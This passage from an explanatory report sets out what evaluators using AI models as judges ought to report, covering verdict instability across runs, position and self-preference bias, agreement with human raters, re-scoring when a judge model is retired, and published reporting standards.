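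The evaluator should also report how many verdicts are missing. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses contained no usable verdict, mostly because the judge kept writing until it reached the length limit. Ayyagari suspects that a very small reasoning allowance caused this. Requiring a fixed response format almost eliminated the problem.

For pairwise comparisons, readers need to know the order in which the judge saw the answers. Ayyagari always showed the fixed opponent's answer first, so any preference for one position could have shifted all the win rates. On 21 of the 29 questions in Yagubyan's study, GPT-4o mini usually preferred the answer labelled A. Yagubyan interprets this as a preference for the first position but concedes that self-preference could explain part of it, because GPT-4o mini had written one answer in each pair.

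The evaluator should also state how it counted ties, since leaving them out raised GPT-4's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 66% to 85%.

### Verdicts that change between runs

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At temperature 0 it should always choose the most probable word, so many evaluators assume that a fixed model version will always give the same verdict at that setting. In September 2026, Ayyagari tested this with four judges on Google's cloud platform. Each judge graded the same stored answers, from ten systems, ten times. The flip rate in the table is the probability that two runs give different verdicts on the same comparison.

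| Judge | Flip rate on Arena-Hard | Flip rate on AlpacaEval | Average score on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 7.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | | 7.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 5.3% | 9.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 9.7% | 8.33 |

Likely causes include tiny rounding differences when the provider's computers process requests in different batches, but Ayyagari did not test these causes. The true rates may be higher, because the platform may have returned some stored verdicts instead of running the judge again. If it did so more often for Haiku, that could explain part of Haiku's consistency.

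Gemini's changes were mostly in 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, where any two runs gave different verdicts about 40% of the time. These changes mostly averaged out, and the best system, the top three and the top five were the same in all ten runs. But Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in at least 51% of the pairs of runs. Haiku's top five differed in at least 36%, despite its very low flip rate, because two systems were almost tied for fifth place. An evaluator should therefore report both how often single verdicts changed and whether the ranking changed.

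Yagubyan found much less stable verdicts in June 2026. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compared pairs of good answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a question differed from its most common verdict, and on one question 56% did. The temperature was 1, and the order of the answers varied at random between runs, so order may explain some of these differences. At temperature 0, the averages fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

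Yagubyan also calls this figure a flip rate, but it is a different statistic from Ayyagari's. If a judge picks one answer in seven of ten runs and the other in three, Yagubyan's flip rate is 30%, while Ayyagari's is 47% because 21 of the 45 pairs of runs disagree. A report should define the term or give the raw counts.

Running each comparison several times and using the majority verdict gives steadier results. In Yagubyan's study, a single run matched the majority of 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and it took 11 runs to reach 95%. But repetition only reveals the judge's usual verdict, which can still be wrong.

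Running the judge repeatedly on the same requests is also an inefficient way to make a win rate more precise. Suppose a system wins half of its comparisons, without ties, and two runs of the judge differ on 5% of them. The variance of a single verdict is 0.25, and run-to-run changes contribute 0.025 of that, half the 5% rate. With 500 requests, each judged once, the margin of error is ±4.4 points. Unlimited repeats would reduce it only to ±4.2, while judging 1,000 requests once would reduce it to ±3.1.

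Ayyagari's results fit this calculation. With Gemini as the judge, six of the nine pairs of neighbouring systems on Arena-Hard were too close to rank confidently, and a perfectly consistent judge would have left the same number unresolved. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs for every published leaderboard entry, and Yagubyan recommends 50 for a leaderboard. An evaluator with a limited budget can instead rerun the judge on only a sample, as in the invented example, and spend the rest on more requests.

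### Candidates, raters and agreement

Evaluators should list every judge and prompt they tried, because picking the best of many inflates the winner's score. The rejected candidates' results also show how much the choice mattered. In the invented example, they show that the judge said to agree best leads by only 2 points, which is inconclusive.

The report should also identify which answers people labelled and which they didn't. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of how well AI agents plan experiments, used two prompts for the agents. Its human ratings cover only answers to the standard prompt, and the paper states that they don't directly validate the judge's scores for answers to the other prompt.

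Such gaps are common in work on several languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveyed 33 such papers that used LLM judges. Eight did not check the judge against any reference. One paper tested a judge of dialogue in five languages against human ratings in English only. Another used GPT-4 to grade Arabic answers and relied on its agreement with people in English. A statement that the judge "agrees with humans" would have been true in both cases, but it would not have covered every language the judge graded.

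Readers also need to know how well the raters agree with each other, measured against the same kind of label as the judge's agreement. The invented example measures both the judges and the people against individual raters.

A report that gives percent agreement should also give kappa. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, the judge agreed with the author labels on whether the descriptions in 102 of 105 responses were accurate. But it had passed all 105, including the three inaccurate ones, so its kappa was 0. Reporting the three misses as well makes the problem even clearer.

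The evaluator should report agreement on single items and on rankings separately, as *Beyond Accuracy* does. On individual answers, Spearman's rho between an author's scores and the judge's was 0.43 for designing experiments and 0.68 for predicting their results, lower than the correlations for whole models. The evaluator should also report how many systems and labels the ranking figure is based on. In the invented example, each chatbot has 60 labelled comparisons, so its human win rate has a margin of error of up to 13 points. Judge A's tau of 0.87 and Judge C's 0.82 differ by only one pair of chatbots, which is too small a difference to justify preferring A.

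The distribution of scores lets readers test the claim that other judges score too high. The claim holds for Judge B, which gave 74% of answers at least 8 points, compared with 27% for the human raters. It is weaker for Judge C. The distribution also shows whether a judge has room left at the top of the scale. Gemini had almost no room, because the scores it gave on MT-Bench averaged 9.58.

### Provider ties and a second judge

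Readers should know whether the judge's maker also built any of the systems being ranked. In Ayyagari's study, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only judge that ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard, and all three Claude judges preferred Qwen. This could be self-preference, but a length limit had cut off about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers, and the judges may have treated these incomplete answers differently.

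The same problem affects Ayyagari's main comparison of judges. On Arena-Hard, replacing Gemini with Sonnet 4.5 reversed about 8 of the 45 pairs of systems, and replacing it with Sonnet 4.6 reversed about 13. Ayyagari summarises this as a fifth to a quarter of the pairs. Replacing Gemini with Haiku reversed only about three, and on AlpacaEval no replacement reversed more than about three. The effect of changing the judge therefore depends on both the replacement and the benchmark, so evaluators should test a second judge on their own data.

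Ayyagari also listed 15 expected results, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. With Gemini as the judge, 12 of them held in all ten runs, but only 8 held in every run with every judge used to test them. If a result changes with the judge, the evaluator can still report it, but as one judge's result, with that judge named.

*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, shows that much of this reporting is practical. It names GPT-5.4 mini as its main judge, gives the fixed order of the inputs and hides who wrote each solution. On a subset, it compares the judge with several human graders, repeats the grading three times and tests five other judges.

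Publishing the answers, human labels and individual verdicts lets readers calculate statistics the evaluator left out. A table of averages would not have let He and colleagues measure how human disagreement affected earlier results in software engineering. Ayyagari recommends releasing the scores from every run so that readers can calculate their own margins of error.

### Reporting without human labels

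Evaluators without human labels can report that one judge gives higher scores than another, but not that their chosen judge agrees with people or that other judges are too lenient. An earlier study is weak support for either claim unless it used the same judge version and a similar prompt, task and kind of answer.

The evaluator can still report the judge's version, settings and score distribution, how many planted errors it caught, and the results under a second judge. These checks can reveal a bad judge, but they don't show that a judge agrees with human raters. The headline result should therefore name the judge, as in "Judge A preferred system X in 58% of comparisons", instead of calling X better.

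Even a small random sample is informative. If people label 100 answers and the judge agrees with them on 80, the margin of error is about 8 points. That is too wide to choose between two good judges, but it is enough to show that the judge does much better than guessing on a two-way choice.

### Replacing a retired judge

Providers eventually withdraw old models. Ayyagari had planned to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with an older Gemini Pro judge, but the platform withdrew the older one during the study. An evaluator can keep an open-weight judge indefinitely, although running it on different hardware or software may change some of its verdicts.

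Scores from the old and new judges don't belong in the same ranking. Suppose the old judge gave system X a win rate of 60% and system Y 50%, and the new judge gives a new system, Z, 54%. Combining these scores puts Z second, but when the new judge re-scores the old answers, X gets 52% and Y gets 49%, which puts Z first.

Adjusting the old scores by a fixed amount doesn't solve this. X and Y lost an average of 4.5 points under the new judge, but subtracting 4.5 from X's old score gives 55.5%, still ahead of Z. A fixed adjustment fails whenever the judges differ more on some systems than on others, as they did when Claude 3 Opus replaced GPT-4 Turbo on Arena-Hard.

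A safer procedure is:

1. Store every system's answers, the fixed opponent's answers and the human labels from the beginning.
2. Before the provider withdraws the old judge, run both judges on the stored labelled answers and compare their errors.
3. Re-score all the old systems' answers with the new judge, keeping the requests and the opponent the same.
4. Publish the result as a new version of the leaderboard and report how many pairs of systems changed places.
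5. Leave systems whose answers are missing on the old version instead of estimating their new scores.

If the opponent or the requests change at the same time, the evaluator can't tell how much the new judge changed the ranking. Re-scoring is usually affordable because the systems don't have to answer again. Ten systems with 500 answers each need 10,000 verdicts if the judge sees each pair of answers in both orders. In Han and Kim's study, 40,000 verdicts cost about $157, so 10,000 would cost roughly $40 at the same average price. If the full set is too expensive, the evaluator can re-score all the systems on the same random sample of requests.

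Step 2 reuses old labels, so people still have to label some of the new systems' answers.

### What published guidance asks for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for AI developers that test their models for dangerous capabilities. Version 1 covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. At minimum, developers who use an automated grader must name the grader model, describe its instructions and disclose whether anyone compared it with human experts or another automated grader. For full credit, they must also report any modifications to the grader model, an example prompt, whether it scored each answer several times and a statistic for agreement. Developers who made no comparison can still get full credit by explaining why they made none.

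These rules leave gaps. Developers must give the exact version of the model under test, but only the name of the grader, such as "GPT-4o". One example answer in the standard reports a rank correlation of about 0.8 with three experts on 192 responses. That would satisfy the rules, but a grader could reach 0.8 while scoring every response too high.

Fiedler's checklist from May 2026 would expose that leniency for pass/fail judges, because evaluators must report sensitivity, specificity and J, with confidence intervals. They must also disclose whether they corrected the scores and whether several systems shared one set of human labels. When the judge's error rates are poor or differ between systems, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim instead of looking for the correction that gives the most favourable result. The checklist does not cover the judge's version, its prompt or the order of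 the answers, so an evaluator could complete it without naming the judge.

Chehbouni and colleagues cover more of the process in *LLJ Cards*, a list of 45 questions. They ask for all the models and prompts tried, the results of those trials and, for continuing evaluations, a plan for maintaining or retiring the judge. Most of the questions are open-ended, so a vague answer can satisfy them.

| Item | McCaslin and colleagues | Fiedler | Chehbouni and colleagues | Ayyagari |
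|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version of the judge | Name only | No | Yes, with access date | Yes |
| Prompt | Example, for full credit | No | Yes | No |
| Other judges and prompts tried | No | No | Yes | No |
| Comparison with human labels | Whether there was one | Error rates | Method and metrics | No |
| Agreement between human raters | Only if people do the grading | No | No | No |
| Repeated runs | Whether there were any, for full credit | Only as a source of uncertainty | General question about reliability | At least five |
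| Results under a second judge | Optional | No | No | Yes, or a narrower claim |
| Plan for retiring the judge | No | No | Yes | No |

None of the four specifically requires evaluators to disclose whether the judge's maker also built any of the graded systems, although McCaslin and colleagues warn that graders may favour their own model family.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted broader guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2. NIST describes its practices as preliminary and invited comments until 31 March 2026. The draft focuses on measuring what models can do, and *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment from Princeton University, urges NIST to make reliability an objective too. In Practices 1.1 and 1.2, NIST asks evaluators to define their objectives and then select benchmarks that meet them. The same order works for choosing a judge. An evaluator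 who first decides whether the scores should predict users' preferences or identify correct answers knows which human labels to collect.
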